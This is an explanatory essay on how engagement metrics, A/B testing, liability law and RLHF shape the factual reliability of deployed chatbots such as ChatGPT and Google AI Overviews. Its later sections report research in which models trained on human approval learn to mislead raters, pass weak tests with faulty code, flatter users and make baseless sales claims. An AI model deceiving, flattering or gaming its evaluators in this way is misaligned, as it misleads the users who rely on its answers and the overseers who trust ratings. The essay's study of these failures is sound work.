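# How product incentives affect the factual reliability of deployed AI systems

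## What factual reliability is and how AI products are measured

Factual reliability is how often a deployed AI system's statements are true and supported by the sources it cites, and whether the system declines to answer when it lacks the information. It matters most in products that people use to look things up, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT or the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. Both use large language models, which are programs that have learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. These models sometimes present a plausible falsehood as fact, an error that researchers call a hallucination.

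*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by July 2025, who sent it 18 billion messages a week. Looking for information was among the three most common uses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI.

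Nobody can check billions of answers a week by hand, so companies base product decisions largely on metrics that are easy to collect. Most of these metrics measure what users did and reveal little about whether the answers were accurate. How much that matters depends partly on what "accurate" means, and the word has at least four different meanings.

### Four meanings of "accurate"

In the simplest sense, an AI product is factually reliable if its answers are true. When a user searched for the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview answered 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, according to a newspaper of the time cited in *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times story reprinted in the Miami Herald.

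A model's factual accuracy varies with where its answers come from, so a single accuracy figure means little without knowing the setting. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests built mainly at Google, scored models separately on questions they had to answer from memory, questions they could search the web for, and requests they had to answer from a supplied document alone. OpenAI's o3 scored 57% from memory, 75% with search and 36% with the document. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% from memory and 73% with search. The memory scores are not everyday error rates, because the researchers deliberately made those questions hard by keeping only ones that five other models had all got wrong.

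An answer can also be true without any support from the page it links to. If the Marley answer had been 1986, the first link beneath it would still have led to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photographs of a visit, with no opening date. The startup Oumi tested AI Overviews for the Times, and *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that about 91% contained the correct answer but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. The gap calls for some caution because Oumi sells tools for this kind of checking, and because it graded truth only on the question asked but support on every claim in the summary. One unsupported remark was therefore enough to fail an otherwise good answer. Still, a reader can't use the link to check the answer if the page does not contain the fact.

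An answer can be false even when its source supports it. A BBC podcast host published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and named himself the winner. A day later, Google's answer used the post as a source, ranking him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and citing his win.

A reliable system also gives the same right answer every time it is asked the same question. Google's system may generate a new response to each query, so two people who type the same question seconds apart can get one correct answer and one false one. Rabanser and colleagues developed a consistency score for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks) that also works for questions. The score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successes when a task is run several times. A task that succeeds every time scores 1, and one that succeeds half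 the time scores 0. A task that fails every time also scores 1, because the score measures consistency separately from accuracy.

Measuring consistency separately from accuracy is useful because two systems that are each right 90% of the time can fail in different ways. Suppose one always fails on the same tenth of the questions. It scores 1 for consistency, and its users can learn which topics to avoid. If the other fails on every question one time in ten, it scores 0.64, and its users can't learn what to avoid because it may get a question wrong today that it got right yesterday.

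Finally, a system can be reliable by declining to answer when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, when the reliable response was to say it didn't know.

The weight given to abstention can change which model looks better. On the memory questions of Cheng and colleagues, o3 answered 57.0% correctly and GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, 55.7%. But o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Of the questions each model attempted, o3 got 58.2% right and GPT-5 got 64.3%. That leaves roughly 41 wrong answers per hundred questions for o3 and 31 for GPT-5. Although o3 is slightly ahead on the usual score, GPT-5 is the much better choice for someone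 who acts on the answers without checking them.

### The numbers that product teams watch

Product teams mostly watch a different set of figures.

| Number | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | How many users open the product on a given day | Whether what they read there was true |
| Retention | The share of users who come back after a set time | Whether they came back because of good answers or merely pleasing ones |
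| Thumbs ratings | Approval or disapproval from users who choose to click | Everyone who does not click, and errors the user cannot spot |
| Win rate | How often users prefer one model's answer to another's, side by side | Whether either answer is true |
| Generation success | The share of requests that end in a finished output | Whether the output is true, and whether declining would have been better |
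| Response time | How long the user waits | Any checking that a longer wait would have allowed |
| Cost per answer | What the company spends to produce a response | The user's cost of checking and repairing it |

All of these measures provide some evidence about truth, since a user who catches a chatbot in a false claim may press thumbs-down, or leave and not return. But they reflect only the errors users notice, and people tend to ask questions whose answers they do not already know.

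Some of the figures are also less precise than they look. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in the company's 2025 usage study, according to which OpenAI counted logged-in users by account and logged-out visitors by browser cookie. One person with two devices could therefore be counted twice. It is not clear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

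*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI began tracking ChatGPT use by the hour, day, week and month in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement firm. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that this was controversial inside the company, where researchers had cared about impressive demonstrations and saw no reason to count visitors. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure.

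OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about how much time users spend than about whether they get what they came for. It also says it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning is a sign of usefulness. When the host of the BG2Pod podcast episode *ChatGPT* (2026) asked Turley to divide a hundred points among his metrics, he put them all on long-term retention, meaning whether people are still coming back three months later. He also insisted that the real measure of success is whether the product helps people reach their goals, and that no single number captures it. Three-month retention is a better proxy for value than a day's clicks, but it still measures behaviour, and a person can return for months to a source that is sometimes wrong.

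Speed and cost also influence product decisions. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that his memo called for faster responses, better reliability and the ability to answer a wider range of questions. In a product memo, "reliability" may refer to uptime as easily as to factual accuracy.

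Cost measures can reward accuracy if they include the cost of dealing with errors. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), by its finance chief, Sarah Friar, recommends measuring cost per *successful* task, which is the total cost of the work, including staff time for review and rework, divided by the number of results that met the quality bar. Suppose a cheap model charges one cent an answer and 60 answers in a hundred are usable, while a more expensive one charges two cents and 95 are usable. If each failure costs a dollar of someone's time, the cheap model comes to about 68 cents per good answer and the expensive one to about 7. OpenAI sells the more expensive models, so it has a reason to favor this calculation, but the arithmetic is sound. The measure's weakness is in how it classifies results. Friar sorts them into those that are ready to use, those that need correction and those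 that a person must take over, and a false answer that nobody notices counts as ready to use.

One example of a metric becoming a goal comes from October 2025, when Turley told employees in a memo that OpenAI aimed to increase ChatGPT's daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025). ChatGPT's growth had stalled since the summer, while Google's rival Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Platformer is a technology newsletter whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the same goal, and cite four employees for the message that linked to the memo. OpenAI does not confirm the figure in either report. A team could reach this target without making any answers more truthful, though OpenAI may also have had a target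 for accuracy, since the memo contained other goals that neither report lists.

User counts may no longer be OpenAI's top metric. In December 2026, Radar Digital, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had told employees to put a measure of expected future revenue first.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Once people benefit from raising the number, they find ways to raise it without improving what it was meant to measure.

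Even a test of accuracy can encourage a model to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know". Training a model to get the highest score on such tests therefore trains it to guess.

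### How a model update reaches users

Product metrics affect an AI system's answers mainly through model updates. The fullest public description of this process is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users. It describes only OpenAI's practice as of May 2025.

In training, engineers start with a base model that has learned to predict text and tune it on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals rate qualities such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and these weights are the first place where a metric can affect whether the model's answers are true.

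Changing the weight given to correctness can make a false answer outscore a true one, even if nobody decided to reward falsehood. Suppose a true but unwelcome answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.2 for appeal, while a false but pleasing answer scores 0 for correctness and 0.9 for appeal. If correctness carries 70% of the weight and appeal the rest, the true answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.27. If correctness carries 40%, the false answer scores higher, 0.54 to 0.52.

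The candidate model then goes through offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the results as a "proxy" for how useful the model will be, and also uses them to eliminate versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that for one 2025 update, engineers made many versions and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. If the tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, a version that admits it more often may be eliminated before any user has seen it. Safety tests could stop a release, but at that time OpenAI used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

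Next, experts inside the company talk to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The experts can notice faults that no test covers, but they give opinions rather than the numbers that the other steps produce.

OpenAI then runs a small A/B test, which gives the old and new versions to random groups of users and compares the results. It looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. None of these measures, all listed in the table above, records whether an answer was true, so a more confident but less accurate version could score higher. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an update in which the vibe check came after the A/B test. If that order is right, testers with doubts were arguing against existing test results.

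The company has to weigh all this together when it decides whether to launch. If the user data look good but the experts are uneasy, it must choose between a measured gain and a suspicion. This is the stage at which the company can most openly use a metric to overrule a judgement about whether the answers are any good.

After a release, the company monitors early usage and feedback. If something looks wrong, it can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model with every message) or restore the previous version, which took about a day in April 2025. This works for faults that users can see and complain about, but few users will report a small factual error, such as a museum's opening date that is off by a year.

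## When a false answer costs the company and when it does not

A false answer changes a company's behaviour only if some of the harm falls on the company. If a student copies the wrong opening date for a museum from a chatbot into an essay, the student loses a mark, but the company that runs the chatbot is unaffected.

A false answer can harm the company in several ways. A user who notices the error may stop using the product. Errors that become public may damage the company's reputation. A business that has built the product into its own service may complain or change supplier, and a court or regulator may order the company to pay. All of these require somebody to realise that the answer was false, so the harm to the company depends heavily on how often that happens.

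### What a rise in errors does to retention

Retention can register the errors that users notice, but a worked example shows how faint the effect can be. All its numbers are assumptions.

Suppose 100 million people each ask a product one question, and an update raises the share of false answers from 5% to 7%. That adds 2 million false answers. If users notice one error in ten, they notice 200,000 of them. If noticing an error cuts a user's chance of returning by 5 percentage points, the company loses 10,000 users, or one for every 200 extra false answers. Retention falls by 0.01 percentage points.

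An A/B test would almost certainly miss a fall that small. A common rule of thumb for the size of such a test is

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where *n* is the number of users in each group, *p* is the retention rate and *d* is the difference that the test should detect. The 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If about half of users return, the top of the fraction is 16 × 0.25, or 4. Detecting a difference of 0.0001 then takes 4/0.0001², which is 400 million users per group. The two groups together would come to two thirds of ChatGPT's reported weekly users.

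Now suppose the same update also gives the product a friendlier tone, which raises retention by 0.2 points. A test with about one million users per group is enough to detect that gain. The update would win the test, and it would improve retention overall, since the gain from the tone is twenty times the loss from the errors. A bigger test would give the same result, but grading about 2,300 answers from each version would reveal the rise in errors.

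The assumption of one answer per user matters a great deal. If each user gets 20 answers during the test and the losses add up, retention falls by 0.2 points. That drop cancels the gain from the friendlier tone. Without that gain, a test with a million users per group would detect the drop. The usage figures from Chatterji and colleagues imply about 26 messages per ChatGPT user per week, though many didn't ask for facts. So a long test on regular users might well detect the effect of the extra errors if users notice one in ten. If they notice one in a hundred, the drop shrinks to 0.02 points and the test needs 100 million users per group.

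### Whether users can tell

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers from the text alone. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answer and, in most cases, its explanation. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

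The researchers then measured how often participants put more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 59% and 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which chatbot users don't normally see, scored between 75% and 78%. These probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, and most of it was missing from the explanations.

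A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest kind, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference between the two. A company could therefore make its product seem more reliable by having it write longer explanations.

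Participants trusted answers worded "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the ordinary explanations. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions still did not improve, because people who doubted the model's answer often did not know the right one. They went along with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

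These figures have limitations. The researchers picked questions so that the models would be unsure of many of them, and the models got between 37% and 50% wrong, far more than in the retention example. Most participants knew little about the exam subjects, and those who judged the trivia answers were told not to look anything up, whereas someone at home can check an answer online. The models are also old. Newer ones make fewer crude mistakes, so their remaining errors could be mainly ones that are hard to spot, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

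Even experts can miss false answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reviewed a system's answers to scholarly questions. The answers contained many invented citation details, but the experts rarely caught them in the first round. One expert did so only because the system got that expert's name wrong. In a second round, the experts had a checklist of error types, and particular kinds of hallucination were among the errors they found most often. They evidently could find these errors but had not been looking for them. Some errors were also hard to spot. When asked about "BVI noise" (blade-vortex interaction), the system expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem" and gave a consistent explanation of the wrong thing.

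*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study with a similar figure, in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy, and with 44.2% accuracy in complex cases. Random guessing would have been 50% accurate if the trainees only had to say whether each answer contained a hallucination, and half of the answers did.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States and found high awareness of AI errors. Many respondents said they check the output, for example against other websites. Several of the researchers work at Google, and people tend to overstate their good habits in surveys. Still, the finding is compatible with the experiments, since a person can know that some answers are false without knowing which ones. None of this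 work measures how many errors people catch in everyday use, so the one in ten in the retention example remains a guess.

### Hidden quality and unmeasured work

Economists studied products like this long before chatbots. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, described what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars can't get a fair price and withdraw them, which lowers the average further. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, since a driver whose car now runs can't tell whether the mechanic had to replace the part.

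Users can see at once whether an AI answer is fast, clear and friendly, but they may never find out whether it was true, so its accuracy is a credence good. Suppose that checking an answer against its sources costs half a cent. If users can't see the difference, a company that pays for checking has higher costs than its rivals but doesn't attract more customers. It would do better to spend the half cent on speed, which users notice.

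Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom applied a related idea within a firm in their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

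The mathematics is short. Let *t*₁ be the effort that a product team puts into a measured task, such as raising daily users, and *t*₂ the effort it puts into an unmeasured one, such as making answers true. The cost of this effort to the team is C(*t*₁, *t*₂). Most people take some pride in their work, so the team will do some of the unmeasured task without a reward, up to the point where a little more of it would become a burden. At that point the marginal cost of *t*₂ is zero. If the company then rewards the measured task and *t*₁ goes up, *t*₂ changes at the rate

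dt₂/dt₁ = −C₁₂/C₂₂

Here C₁₂ is how much harder further work on the unmeasured task becomes as the team does more of the measured one, and C₂₂, which is positive, is how much harder it becomes as the team does more of the unmeasured task itself. When the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and rewarding user growth reduces the effort spent on truth. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about both tasks may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward the measurable one.

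The argument depends on the sign of C₁₂, which can be positive or negative in AI development. Correctness and user appeal compete for weight in training, but building a more capable model tends to make answers both more accurate and more pleasant to read. If the tasks help each other in this way, C₁₂ is negative and a reward for growth would also increase accuracy. The argument therefore gives more reason to worry about how companies tune and select a given model than about whether models improve from year to year. It also assumes that rewards depend on the metrics. A daily-user target such as the one in Turley's memo is some evidence of this, but it is weaker evidence than a bonus in a contract.

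### When accuracy pays

Companies also have financial reasons to avoid false answers. A company that hopes to keep its customers for years could lose much of its future revenue if it gets a reputation for making things up. In February 2023, Google published an advertisement for its chatbot Bard in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers noticed, the press reported it, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Investors may also have disliked the rest of the launch, so the error may not explain all of the fall, but it probably gave people at Google a reason to care about accuracy.

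A company's concern for its reputation works best against errors that many people see. A false sentence in an advertisement reaches a wide audience, including the few people who know it is wrong, but a chatbot may give the same sentence to a thousand people one at a time, and perhaps none of them knows the subject well enough to notice the error.

Business customers are better placed to check a model's accuracy. A bank that wants a model to answer questions about its accounts already knows the right answers, so it can write a test and compare suppliers. About 150 questions per model are enough to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 15% one. In terms of the multitask model, the test makes accuracy a measured task. The bank also pays to fix mistakes, so Friar's measure of cost per successful task makes sense to such a buyer.

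Law firms pay well for research tools and face embarrassment or worse if a citation is false, so the companies that make these tools have reason to make them accurate. When Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024, the tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, as one would expect if paying customers reward accuracy. They still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, even though the companies had advertised them as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations.

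How a company earns its money also matters. A company funded by advertising earns revenue from each search or visit, and a poor answer can lead to another search. In 2012, Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a bug during an experiment on the search engine Bing had shown users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Microsoft would have kept the bug if it had relied on those two numbers alone. The researchers instead recommended counting how often users come back, reasoning that people return to a search engine that works. But Bing's users could see that the results were bad, while someone who receives a fluent false answer may have no reason to search again or to stay away.

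A subscription gives the company less reason to want a second query, since the customer pays the same however many questions they ask and each answer costs the company money. Losing a user also costs more. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and a free user brings in $1 a month from advertising, losing the subscriber costs the company twenty times as much, so it should be willing to spend far more on avoiding errors that subscribers notice. Errors that users don't notice cost the company nothing under either arrangement, and a subscriber may renew because of the friendly tone, just as a free user may come back for it. Subscriptions therefore reward accuracy more than advertising does, but mainly where customers can notice the errors. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it, and OpenAI began testing advertisements there in early 2026.

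### Courts that make the company pay

A court can make a company pay for a false answer even when overall use of the product does not fall. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after the journey, and the airline refused to pay. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer, and pointed out that the reply linked to a page with the correct rule.

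The tribunal rejected both points in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Few people would go to a tribunal for so small a sum, but the principle matters more because it puts the cost of a false answer on the business that chose to use the chatbot. That business can then press its supplier for a better one.

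The Munich ruling of 28 May 2026 goes further, because it concerns the company that runs the AI. The regional court, LG München I (2026), heard a complaint from a Munich publisher and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with a yes. It then described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes, and associated the publisher with unrelated firms. None of the pages listed beneath the summary made that connection, and the first, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publisher.

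Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. German courts do not expect a search engine to check every page it finds, and hold it liable only after somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. But the judges held that an AI Overview is Google's own content, because Google's system words and structures it and, in this case, added claims that were not in the sources. They also held that Google could check the text, at least by comparing it with the pages it is based on. They did not think that requiring this would endanger the internet, since people can find their way around with ordinary search results.

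Google's lawyers also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. LG München I answered that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, which are liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that if everybody had to distrust the overviews and check every link, the overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them. This reasoning is a problem for any company that advertises quick answers and tells users in the small print to verify them.

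The direct cost to Google was modest. The court awarded no damages. It barred Google from repeating most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and ordered it to pay 80% of the court costs. The judgment leaves open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. The publisher had complained by email and then through Google's online form, and the judges found that even then Google had not compared the summary with its sources. If the duty begins only with a complaint, Google can meet it by handling complaints well, without making its other overviews more accurate. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

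A court in the US state of Georgia had reached a different result in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT carried a warning that it could be wrong. Walters's case was also weaker than the publisher's in other ways, because the journalist had not believed the claim and Walters could show no damage. But the two courts differ on how far a general warning shifts responsibility for an error from the company to the user.

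Both cases also concerned the reputation of the person or firm described in the answer. Defamation law gives no remedy to the user who asked the question, and most false answers defame nobody.

### Medical advice and consumer protection

Users themselves have a better chance in court when a false answer injures them. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) concerns Scott Winters, who asked ChatGPT in July 2025 whether he should go to hospital about tenderness in his groin. According to the complaint, GPT-4o called it "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of an existing condition and not dangerous. Hours later he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries in the lungs. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that he accuses OpenAI of negligence and of practising medicine without authorisation, and that he seeks damages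 and a halt to the company's dedicated health product. The lawsuit may be the first to seek to hold a general-purpose chatbot's owner liable for bad medical advice.

OpenAI replied that its terms of service rule out using ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs a doctor, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. The same article says about a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 200 million people, ask about health. If the terms defeat the claim, those users bear the harm from a false medical answer; otherwise, such an answer becomes one of the more expensive mistakes a chatbot can make for the company.

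On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection law. Most of the allegations concern harm to children, self-harm and violence (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The allegation closest to factual reliability is that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice while OpenAI presents it as safe. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and then abusing that trust. OpenAI responds that it has built strong protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

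A consumer protection case could cost a company much more than a single user's claim. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued on 1 June 2026 and is asking for up to $10,000 per violation. At that maximum, a thousand violations would total $10 million, and a product with a billion users could reach a thousand very quickly if a court counted each answer or each user as a violation. Levy notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state.

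But these laws punish deception, which a company can stop either by improving its answers or by promising less. A suit over safety claims might therefore lead the company to advertise more carefully without changing the model.

The investigations may at least reveal the metrics. New York's attorney general has demanded documents from OpenAI about advertising, user engagement and retention, and its internal policies for its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. These documents could show whether the company knew that a change would raise both retention and errors, which outsiders can now only guess.

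### When the user pays the fine

OpenAI paid nothing in the best-known case of false AI citations, even though a court punished the error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. One of the two who filed the brief had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. OpenAI was not a party to the case.

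Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings, and the penalties fall on the people who sign them. This is reasonable because American procedural rules make lawyers responsible for what they file, and a lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes. Many economists of law would put the cost of an accident on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, and for any single brief that is surely the lawyer. Across all briefs it is less clear who that is, since a vendor could build one automatic check of every citation for every user. As long as only the lawyers pay, the vendor's reason to build that check is the risk of losing law firms as customers.

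## How user approval becomes a training signal

People rate AI answers whether or not they can tell if the answers are true, and companies train new versions of their models on those ratings. If raters miss an error and prefer a false answer to the true one, training makes the model give more similar false answers.

### From a click to a change in the model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022, OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued the text it was given, into a model that followed instructions.

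The process starts when a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they judge better. Companies pay contractors to make these comparisons, but they can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices from their own users.

Training needs scores for far more answers than people could ever rate. Engineers therefore use the judgements to build a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a person would choose. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and a standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

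P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. Engineers adjust the reward model until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. A thumbs rating concerns only one answer, so the simplest approach is to predict the chance of a thumbs-up.

These scores then serve as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because unlimited training on the score can produce nonsense that happens to score well. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is a model that gives answer *y* with a probability proportional to

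p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the probability that the original model would have given it. The smaller β is, the more the score matters.

Neither formula contains a term for truth. A company can add a separate reward for correctness, as OpenAI does, but this part of the training favors a true answer only if people tend to choose it.

### When raters cannot check the facts

Suppose a question has a true answer and a false but more pleasing one. One rater in ten knows the true answer and always picks it. The rest can't tell which is true, and pick the pleasing answer 60% of the time. The false answer then wins 54% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher score. More than one rater in six would have to know the true answer for it to win most of the comparisons.

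Training can turn that narrow majority into a large one. A 54% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.16 between the two scores. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives the false one 83% of the time when β is 0.1 and 96% of the time when β is 0.05.

Let *e* be the share of answers that are false, *q* the chance that a rater notices a false answer, and *c* the reward lost when one is noticed. The average penalty is *e* × *q* × *c*, so halving *q* raises the model's reward exactly as much as halving *e*. The effects on users are very different. If 10 answers in a hundred are false and raters notice half of them, 5 false answers go unnoticed. Halving *e* lowers that number to 2.5, while halving *q* raises it to 7.5.

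*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen in practice, using small models that are now old. In one experiment, a version of Meta's Llama 2 answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model built on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), a public site where visitors compare chatbots. They then gave experienced readers the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right, and paid them double for a correct decision.

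After the training, readers approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. Readers accepted wrong answers 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%. When the training instead used a reward model built on careful judgements of this same kind of task, the share of questions that readers judged wrongly rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

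The original model's wrong answers were often easy to spot, for instance because they first defended one option and then the other. The trained model argued consistently, quoted selectively from the passage and made up statistics that readers found convincing.

A parallel experiment with computer programs had a similar result. Training rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two very simple tests, and computer science and engineering students then had ten minutes to judge each program. They accepted 47.9% of the faulty programs written after this training, compared with 29.6% of those written before it. The later programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so carelessness does not explain the result.

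Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy then improved, and the models misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. This suggests the problem lies in what raters can detect rather than in reinforcement learning itself. Three minutes is a short time to check an argument about a long passage, but most ChatGPT users probably spend far less before clicking thumbs up or down, and they aren't paid for accuracy.

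### Rewarding satisfaction, sales and votes

The same training can teach a model to make claims for which it has no basis. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. The paper studies an AI shopping assistant whose customers want a particular feature, such as 5G in a phone. Customers see only the prices and have to ask the assistant about everything else. The researchers either told the assistant whether the cheapest product had the feature or left that information out. Customers are happiest to hear that the cheapest product has the feature, so training for immediate satisfaction favours that answer.

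For Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, the assistant's claims changed as follows:

| What the assistant's information showed | Said yes before training | Said yes after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the assistant had no information, the right response was to admit that. Training it for user satisfaction reduced how often it did so from 62.3% of cases to 9.7%.

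One possible explanation is that training damaged the model's grasp of the facts. To test this, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each statement being true. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where *r* is here the correlation between those probabilities and what the assistant told customers. An index of 0 means that its claims followed the probabilities perfectly, and 1 means that they had nothing to do with them. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The model could still separate true statements from false ones fairly well when asked directly, but its sales talk depended on the difference much less.

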